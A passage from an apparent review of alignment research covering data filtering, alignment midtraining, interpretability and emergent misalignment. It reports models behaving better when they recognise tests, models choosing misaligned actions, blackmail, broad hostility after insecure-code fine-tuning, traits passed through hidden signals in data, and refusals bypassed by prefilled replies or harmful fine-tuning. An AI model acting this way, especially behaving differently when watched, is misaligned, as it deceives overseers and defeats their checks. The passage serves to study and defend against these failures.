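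Rathi and Radford found that, for medicine, models with token filtering generalised better after refusal training than the unfiltered model did. This result contradicts one worry about this approach, which is that a model might need to understand a subject to refuse questions about it.

Their method also made some use of interpretability, since knowledge of one model's internals helped choose the data for another. They labelled medical tokens using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features, meaning directions or units that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then used those labels to train classifiers that need little compute, and this worked better than supervised labelling.

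### Putting the removed text to work

Filtering only withholds examples of the forbidden subject, so the model keeps whatever it can work out from the remaining text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also uses the removed documents to train the model against the subject. It ranks the corpus by medical content and removes the top documents until 20% of the tokens are gone. Training then proceeds as usual, except that after every 50 steps the method takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical documents. This reverses the usual update, making the next word of a medical text less likely.

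Glarou and Jaggi measured how much medical fine-tuning each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. At about 1 billion parameters, the model with document filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, the one with token filtering needed 0.23 million, and their own model needed 2.09 million. Their model needed about 3 times as many tokens as the document-filtered model at the smallest size, rising to about 20 times as many at the largest. Their method also made the model slightly worse on general text, with a larger drop on biology questions.

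Two million tokens is still only around 0.01% of what the model saw in pre-training. Document filtering also looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it held up against fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Much of this gap is probably due to the different measures used. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style, whereas answering the biology questions requires particular facts. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned their two largest sizes for longer, their models kept medical knowledge out better than document-filtered models did, but ended up level with token-filtered models on the medical tests.

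### What developers disclose

Commercial developers have published little about how they filter pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several mentioned removing harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. In August 2025, Anthropic described experiments with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In July 2026, it presented a method that keeps such knowledge in separate modules, which a developer can switch on for some users and off for others.

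Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much curation goes into a current open-weight model. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion curated tokens. Reflection has separate procedures for web pages, for code, and for scientific text and PDFs. It also removes duplicates and material that overlaps with the tests it will later use ("decontamination"). These steps are meant to improve the quality of the data and keep the test results fair.

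In Reflection's headline safety figures, Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures measure how the released version responds, not what it knows, and people who download Beam can fine-tune it.

### Harmful answers from harmless text

Even a filter that caught every harmful document might not be enough, because models combine what they learn. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Beyond Safe Data* with an artificial world, MedSafetyWorld, where invented drugs lead to good or bad health outcomes. A statement that drug B causes heart failure counts as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but telling somebody which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful. Because the researchers generate all the text themselves, they can remove every harmful example.

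They trained models with 135 million parameters on several versions of this corpus and then taught them to refuse harmful requests. All of them refused when asked directly. But the model trained without the harmful texts still gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases when an attacker supplied the first word of its reply, and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned which drugs cause which outcomes and could work back from an outcome to a drug that causes it. Rewriting the harmful texts as warnings worked even less well. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but the model's accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.46% to 53.89%.

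Li and colleagues propose leaving the knowledge in and teaching the model to check itself. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, they split each document into passages of around 100 words, and a small classifier labels each passage safe or unsafe. They insert the label after the passage, and after an unsafe one they add a signal to stop writing. The model therefore learns to judge text as it learns to produce it. In MedSafetyWorld, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75%.

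They also tried the method on real text, with models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. A model trained this way recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for a model that learned to write the labels only during fine-tuning. It also kept checking itself for longer when attackers fine-tuned it on harmful examples.

Safety Reflection Pretraining depends on the developer controlling how the model is fine-tuned and run. In the main tests, the developer could mix some of its own safety examples into a customer's fine-tuning data and start each reply with a cue for the safety check. Without those two measures, the success rate of harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%. The method therefore suits models that customers use through a company's servers, while removing knowledge suits models that anyone can download. This difference would be expected if Safety Reflection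 Pretraining teaches the model a habit and removing knowledge leaves a gap in what it knows.

### What the model expects an AI to be

Filtering has worked less well against bad tendencies than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

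Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the clearest test of whether text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models. One trained on ordinary text. Another trained on ordinary text after they had filtered out texts about evil machines and similar characters, along with most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of generated documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. The AI gives in to a temptation in one model's generated documents and resists it in the other's.

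To test the models, the researchers wrote 4,174 dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Of the dilemmas, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the generated documents covered scenarios like these. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

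| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit extended to the textbook questions. The good documents often described the AI considering the harmful option and explained why it chose otherwise. The filtered model had hardly encountered such decisions. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well after fine-tuning as adding them throughout, so a developer can get most of the effect without starting again. The average score across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

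All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But the model trained on stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has a clear idea of it.

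In these tests, small models had to choose between two written options, and the researchers trained each model only once. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test closer to commercial practice. Midtraining comes after the main part of pre-training and before fine-tuning. The team trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on the good documents from Tice and colleagues and another on the bad ones, using about 340 million tokens for each. They then trained both copies to reason with RL on mathematics, code and other questions. They left the AI documents out of a third copy's training.

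On the original dilemmas, the three copies came out in the expected order, although the differences were smaller. In most of the chat tests, the copies trained on documents about good AIs and bad AIs did about equally well, and both matched or beat the third. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. Perhaps documents of either kind made the subject of alignment more prominent, so later training could build on it. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and tried only one dataset, so a different mixture might still work. But choosing documents this way is not yet a dependable way to give a model its character, because the effect faded as the tests became more realistic.

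### Teaching the specification first

A developer can train on documents about the principles it wants its own model to follow, rather than on general stories about AI, as Anthropic did with Claude's constitution and in Model Spec Midtraining. Teaching the specification first is meant to influence what the model learns from later examples of aligned behaviour.

The method addresses the problem that CoinRun illustrates, in which the training examples fit two goals equally well. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) created a similar ambiguity for language models. In their invented world, an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. It can follow a charter whose fixed rules share out work fairly, or it can pick the cheapest crew. The team trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers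 who maximise profit. All the models then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice.

The researchers tested GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on cases where the motives conflict. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After training on the same amount about profit, it chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents can therefore determine which motive a model follows when the examples are consistent with both.

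The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The model trained on the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. It still knew the charter as well as before and was about as likely to say it preferred rules to profit, so anyone who judged the two versions by talking to them would have missed the change.

The documents also did little for rules that the examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them, while a smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gain shrank further when the team removed worked examples of these rules from the documents and kept only descriptions. When models were trained with RL instead of imitation and did not reason in writing, the documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. Models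 that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues used a simple invented task and trained most versions only once, and they expect large developers to have better methods. Kutasov and colleagues' more encouraging result came from RL that agreed with the documents. Real training mixtures are unlikely to be so consistent. Among millions of examples, 2% could easily reward something else.

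### Testing for a missing fact and a missing aim

A developer who has removed a fact from the training data can test directly whether the model knows it. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models about biological threats, gave them sample questions and answers, and tried to teach them the subject with 300 million tokens of training. A cleverer attack might still succeed, and they acknowledge that such tests cannot establish the worst case. But whether a model knows a fact is a clear question, and other researchers can repeat the tests on the published models.

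There is no comparable way to check that a model lacks an unwanted aim. Good choices can fit more than one aim, as with the coin agent, and the two charter models show that asking the model is not enough either. Baines and colleagues could tell the motives apart because they had invented both and could set up cases where following the charter meant choosing a different crew from the cheapest one. Testers of a commercial model have to guess what the rival aim might be before they can write such a case.

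## The case for understanding models, in its strong and its modest form

If testers must guess at an unwanted aim before they can write a test for it, they could instead look for the aim inside the network. Researchers argue for this approach in a strong or a modest form. In the strong form, developers cannot trust a model's alignment until they know the mechanism behind its behaviour. Until then they can only train, test and patch, without knowing why a fix worked or where it will fail. In the modest form, partial knowledge of a model's internals is worth having wherever it solves a safety problem better than a simpler method.

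Both forms draw mainly on mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as the search for the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities.

### Training without knowing why

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues for urgent work on understanding models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He says many of the risks of AI arise because nobody can see how the models work. Training might produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it. Outside observers would have little evidence either way, because a model that nobody has caught deceiving people may be honest or may be good at hiding its deception. Opacity also makes it hard to convince sceptics, since nobody can show them a model planning a deception.

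Amodei wants something like a medical scan for models. Developers could scan a model before fine-tuning and again afterward to see whether it worked, as a doctor does when treating a patient. In 2025 he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems this way by 2027. He thinks nobody can stop AI progress but people can still steer it.

He also suggests using interpretability as a test set, a check that plays no part in training. A model trained against a scan might learn to represent deception differently while continuing to deceive.

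Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, call internal transparency a basic requirement for aligned systems. They argue that RLHF improves a model's outputs but leaves its internal logic unchanged, so the model may produce aligned answers while pursuing a misaligned objective. Taken literally, this is wrong, because RLHF changes the weights. But it doesn't specify what the internal logic should become, and developers who look only at the outputs don't learn what it has become. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced blackmail in Claude but couldn't fully explain why training on documents worked better than training on chats.

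Sengupta and colleagues want causal evidence about what happens inside a model, and one way to get it is activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A researcher runs the sentence about Poland again, but replaces one component's activations with those from the sentence about France. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information about which country the sentence mentions. If the answer stays the same, the information may be somewhere else. The experiment can therefore count against a hypothesis, whereas a plausible explanation of the model's reasoning may be impossible to check.

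They would also design models for inspection from the start, with separable modules, sparser representations and permanent records of internal states. An auditor or insurer could then trace a decision to the parts that produced it. They accept that these constraints would make the models somewhat less capable.

The limitations that Sengupta and colleagues list are serious for a proposed requirement. Several mechanistic explanations may fit the same behaviour, activation patching does not yet scale to frontier models, and researchers can produce "explanation theater", compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. Sengupta and colleagues still rate mechanistic interpretability as more scalable than RLHF, which developers already use on very large models. They make a reasonable case that internal evidence would be valuable, but do not show that anyone can yet meet the standard they set.

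### Breaking activations into features

Many of a network's neurons, its simple computing units, are polysemantic, which means they respond to several things that seem unrelated. For example, researchers found one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This makes individual neurons hard to interpret, even though they are the obvious place to start looking inside a network.

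The leading explanation has been superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it may spread each concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this arrangement adds no capacity, but 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

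Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which Rathi and Radford used to label medical tokens, are an attempt to undo this mixing. An SAE is a small extra network that researchers train on a model's activations. Let *x* be the list of activations at one point in the model. The SAE converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths, *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, none of them negative, and then tries to reconstruct *x*:

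*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d*ᵢ is a direction in the space of activations that the SAE learns during its training, and *b* is a fixed offset. In a standard version, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of features, so most of the strengths are zero for any given text. A larger λ gives a shorter but usually less accurate description of the activations.

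A person or another AI then reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and names it, for example "medical terms". The formula rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction but doesn't measure whether features match human concepts. Researchers hoped that sparse features would be meaningful, and they have to check this separately.

### Choosing what each example teaches

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) proposes using such features to control training. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the argument. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February.

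Goodfire describes the present cycle of training, testing and adjusting as guess-and-check, because developers find out what a model has learned from the data only after it has learned it. Goodfire would rather inspect and correct each update during training, which it compares to closed-loop control in engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature and adjusts the heating in response.

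The essay illustrates the idea with a text that does basic mathematics in the voice of a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at mathematics and also teaches it always to talk like a pirate. To separate these effects, Goodfire computes a score for each SAE feature:

score*ᵢ* = average over tokens *t* of *fᵢ*(*t*) × (*dᵢ* · *g*(*t*)).

Here *g*(*t*) is the gradient, which describes how small changes in the activations at token *t* would affect the loss. The product *dᵢ* · *g*(*t*) measures how closely the gradient lines up with the feature's direction. Multiplying by *fᵢ*(*t*) gives more weight to tokens where the feature is active. A large score, positive or negative, suggests that training on the text would affect that feature. In Goodfire's example, the affected features included pirate speech, but also encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So".

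Ordinary training accepts all these changes together. Goodfire wants developers to be able to keep what the model learns about mathematics and reject the pirate speech. The essay says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, a language model with a constitution would observe every update and decide which lessons the model being trained should generalise. The constitution's principles would then guide the weight updates directly, unlike in Constitutional AI.

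Goodfire concedes that nobody needs this method in the pirate example. A developer could generate plain solutions, or use DPO with pairs of plain and pirate answers. The method would be more useful if it revealed an unwanted lesson that nobody had anticipated, such as "run right" in CoinRun. But the lesson would have to appear among the features, under a label that somebody recognised as a problem. If the SAE missed it or divided it among many harmless-looking features, a developer would approve the update without noticing the lesson.

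Goodfire acknowledges that much work remains and that its current techniques shape relatively simple behaviours. It also says that networks have structure that linear directions do not capture, that features may change their meaning during training, and that long RL runs produce far more information than current tools can handle.

Goodfire's proposal also conflicts with Amodei's idea of a test set, because a tool that guides training no longer gives an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability techniques and testing with another. This would help if the two sets failed in different ways, but they could miss the same problem if both relied on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts. Goodfire reports early success at using a probe (a small classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations) to reduce made-up answers, and says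 the probe continued to detect them after RL.

### Judging the tools by what they solve

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has abandoned complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team explains the decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), largely by describing its experience with SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on them, hoping they would provide a readable description of any activation.

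The team mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with a given number of active features. Its designs improved on this measure, but nobody could say how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but seemed highly unrealistic, and the team didn't know how small the error had to be before people could rely on the SAE's description. Other researchers have tested SAEs on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that common aggregate scores often don't show whether a feature reflects something the network learned.

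The team learned more from practical tasks. In one, it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe calculates *w* · *x* + *b* from the activations and flags the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. The team compared this with a probe that could use only a few SAE features. It expected the SAE probe to work better on out-of-distribution prompts, because a classifier built from recognisable concepts should be less likely to rely on incidental patterns in its training examples. The prediction was mostly wrong. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model.

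Other groups had trouble too. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model got different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical work such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

These results count against using SAEs to detect a concept that researchers can already define. A probe needs labelled examples of harmful prompts, but training it on them takes little compute. An SAE needs no such labels, so it may reveal something that nobody knew to look for. The DeepMind team still considers SAEs useful for this kind of discovery, and work from June in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool. Discovery may matter more than detection for verifying a model's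 goals, but it is also harder to score.

The DeepMind team now grounds its projects in proxy tasks, which are objective tasks that stand in for a larger safety goal. Success on a good proxy task would make the team more confident that it was approaching that goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and designing more complex ones only when these have failed.

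The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Its measured misalignment rate on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. The researchers identified a direction in its activations associated with this awareness of being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) emphasises that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

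The 8% is good evidence that the 0% was misleading, and the researchers got it without understanding most of the network. It is not a reliable estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in real use, because the intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and changing activations can have side effects. Leike's team later judged the effect of test awareness to be fairly minor in Opus 4.5, so its size varies between models.

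### One layer among several

Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is on course to provide highly reliable evidence that a very capable model is safe. Current interpretability tools describe a network incompletely, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. He still wants developers to use these tools alongside tests and monitoring, because a deceptive model would then have to get past several imperfect checks.

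Nanda took a similar view in an interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that models are too complex and messy for him to see a realistic way of getting the robust guarantees that some people want. Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

Several layers of checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a behavioural test and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models. Together they miss 4% if their misses are independent, but still 20% if both miss the same models. Developers can estimate this overlap for flaws they have planted, but it could be different for a flaw that arose unnoticed in training.

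*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the modest approach will crowd out work on understanding models. Interpretability takes a lot of resources, and if researchers always compare it on a metric with methods that take fewer, only the work that does well on the metric will survive. The essay argues that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

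A critic in the discussion of DeepMind's post argues that research that must promise useful results within ten years may miss the most important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the practical effects of their theories before they had the theories. Another participant replies that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that people can substantially reduce risks without a deep theory of intelligence.

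The DeepMind team does leave room for curiosity-driven research, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check whether the findings are useful. It also says that ambitious reverse-engineering need not stop. Its own year with SAEs supports such checks, because the researchers were making steady progress on a measure from which they learned little. Aims or failures that nobody has thought of are a harder problem, because nobody can set a proxy task for them. Chen and colleagues' agents had the same problem.

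### Does a neuron have one meaning?

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire revived the ambitious programme in October 2026 with an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped establish the view he now rejects. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper that presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of unrelated concepts, because it responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) notes that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata attributes many other apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't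 contain "iy". On this view, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as related, whereas superposition puts unrelated meanings together to save space.

He supports the argument with two estimates. In 2023, while he was at OpenAI, an automated effort interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about 5,200. Using newer AI tools, he has now examined a random sample of 500 and judges that about 70% have one main meaning. The other estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent language model. These audits counted "neuron poles", the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation, because each direction may do a different job. Mowshowitz quotes the results in *I Can See Everything* (2026): roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

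Mowshowitz finds the work valuable but warns against treating this as a rise from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures come from different models and different standards of what counts as an interpretation. Even within GPT-2 XL, the change from 1.7% to 70% partly reflects the difference in standards. The main worry is how the people and AI tools decided that a neuron had one meaning. Chance is a smaller worry, because a random sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points.

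This is one of Nanda's objections. According to IBTimes UK, he finds the work interesting but thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common among almost any set of things. In *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Dean W. Ball imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, then explains that all of them come from Italy.

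A fair test is to write the label first and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. If the label is "Italian products", the neuron should respond to an Italian racing bicycle but not to a similar one from Japan. The V-shape label does fairly well by this standard, because it covers pool tables as well as cats. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. The findings had not been peer-reviewed, and he had promised a technical companion paper with results from much larger models.

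Nanda also objects that even if every label were right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not reveal what a combination of neurons does. In a deliberately silly example described by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The gaps in the labelling also matter, because leaving 2–4% of neuron poles unexplained would mean 20,000 to 40,000 unexplained poles in a model with a million.

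Cammarata has a partial answer. He expects understanding to accumulate as in a crossword, where each solved word limits the possibilities for its neighbours. He also thinks "deception" is too crude a search target, because it probably consists of many smaller mechanisms that researchers will recognise only after mapping the network around them. Mapping the whole network might therefore be easier than finding the dangerous part on its own. He suggests that this may be most of what the field needs, but calls that claim "highly speculative". His essay makes the strong form more promising, but cataloguing a model's neurons is still some way from explaining its goals.

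### Steam engines and failures that tests do not show

People who rely on fine-tuning can reply that technology has often worked before there was a theory to explain it. Ball points out that steam engines worked long before anyone understood the mechanics behind them, and that the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics. Doctors have also prescribed effective drugs without knowing how they worked. If a training method reliably produces good behaviour, it may seem unreasonable to wait for a complete explanation before using it.

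The reply works well where failures are visible. Owners can tell when an engine stalls or a boiler bursts, and engineers can compare designs by counting the failures. Language models have many faults of this kind. Users notice when a coding assistant writes a program that doesn't run, and developers can change the training data and check whether the next version does better.

Behavioural testing works less well when the model, unlike a boiler or a tumour, can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test, so running more tests of the same kind could have produced more reassuring results of zero failures. Developers can make the tests more realistic, or check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the test. Both are still behavioural methods, and they stop helping if the model recognises the realistic tests too and does not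 write down that it has.

Engineers improved boilers partly by studying the ones that exploded. Developers can learn from models' failures in the same way, as long as the failures are small enough to recover from. They can't rely on this approach for a failure that does lasting damage the first time, so the case for evidence other than past behaviour is strongest for failures of that kind.

But hidden failures are a problem for interpretability too. A tool that finds no deception may have missed it, and a label that fits a neuron on every example so far may be wrong on the next one. No current model would meet a requirement for a complete mechanistic explanation, and Nanda doubts that tools will ever provide the guarantees such a requirement assumes. The engineering reply is therefore a good argument against requiring developers to understand a model fully before they use it. Partial evidence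 from inside the model is still worth using, since with Sonnet 4.5 it changed an incorrect result from the behavioural tests.

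## Whether a dataset shows what a model will learn from it

Interpretability tools usually examine a model after it has learned from its data, but developers who align a model by choosing the data need to know before training how a given set of examples will change it. The simplest way to predict this is to read the examples and assume the model will learn the behaviour they show. Since early 2025, several experiments have tested that assumption, and some of the results surprised the researchers who ran them.

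### Insecure code and hostile answers

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, following up work the team first released in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability the assistant never mentioned. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also changed in conversations unrelated to code, where it claimed that AIs should enslave humans, gave harmful advice to people with ordinary questions, and praised Nazi ideology.

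To measure this, the researchers asked the models open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another AI scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

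Betley and colleagues compared the insecure-code models with three controls. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply but did not become broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for vulnerable code, for example for a lesson. This did not cause broad misalignment either. The same answers can therefore produce a hostile model or an ordinary one, depending on the requests that precede them, and a filter that judged only the answers would rate the two datasets alike. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the intent the examples imply as well as to their content.

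Safety training is not the cause, because a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also became misaligned. Stopping training early did not look like a reliable fix either, because models trained on insecure code began to differ from those trained on secure code in their tendency towards misaligned answers after about 40 training steps, when skill at the coding task was still improving. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

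Only the breadth of the result is surprising. Anyone who reads these datasets can see that something is wrong with them, so a developer might hope to avoid such results by rejecting data with visible faults.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) tested data with no visible fault. They studied distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". They told a teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. After removing everything except correctly formatted numbers, they fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher with no such preference did not have this effect. The researchers call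 the effect subliminal learning.

Misalignment passed between models in the same way. This time the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model fine-tuned on insecure code, and the researchers also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The student gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the controls. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems, and the researchers discarded wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. About 8% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, including some that recommended murder. The rate for controls was less than 1%.

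Transmission depended on the two models starting from the same weights. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly did, reliably passed preferences to each other, but GPT-4.1 nano and the open model Qwen2.5-7B did not. Putting the numbers in a model's prompt, instead of training the model on them, never produced the preference. This suggests that the numbers contain no message that a model could read in its prompt.

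Cloud and colleagues prove that a tendency of this kind exists in neural networks generally. A simplified calculation gives the reason. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let *J* be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J*Δ. One step of training to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The inner product with the teacher's own change is

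Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0.

So for any input, the student's step never goes against the teacher's change Δ, and it goes partly in the same direction unless *J*Δ is zero. If Δ was a training step that lowered a loss that penalises disliking owls, the student's step lowers that loss too. The argument requires both networks to start from the same weights, because otherwise the same change could have a different effect in each. The effect also appeared in a small image network, where a student learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher's unrelated extra outputs on random images.

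The theorem covers one small step and does not say how large the effect will be after thousands of them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that in practice it depends on a cheap method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a matrix of weights *W*₀ fixed and adds a product of two much thinner matrices:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in open models was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at low and high ones. It vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights.

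The effect also depended on the prompt. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the figure was 12.9%. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers switched off the LoRA changes at one word of the prompt, the model's name.

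These results make it less likely that a developer who trains all of a model's weights will pass on strong traits by accident. It is unclear whether they apply to the GPT models, where the effect is more reliable, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The results also do not help anyone predict a model's behavior from its training data, because the wolf preference depended on the rank and the prompt, neither of which is visible in the numbers.

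### Harmless examples that add up

Data can also mislead without containing hidden signals. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI and worked on both of the original studies, described an example in an interview with Qureshi (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast. His group fine-tuned a model on 90 answers to questions such as what its favourite soup was and who its favourite composer was. Many people share any one of these tastes, but together they fit Adolf Hitler. The training data did not name him and contained nothing about politics. Afterwards the model gave its name as Adolf Hitler and talked about expanding Germany's territory. Similar experiments worked with US presidents, including early ones about whom far less has been written.

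A filter that examines one example at a time would pass all 90. A person who read them together might guess the answer, as Evans concedes, but a model stores information about many more obscure people than any reader knows.

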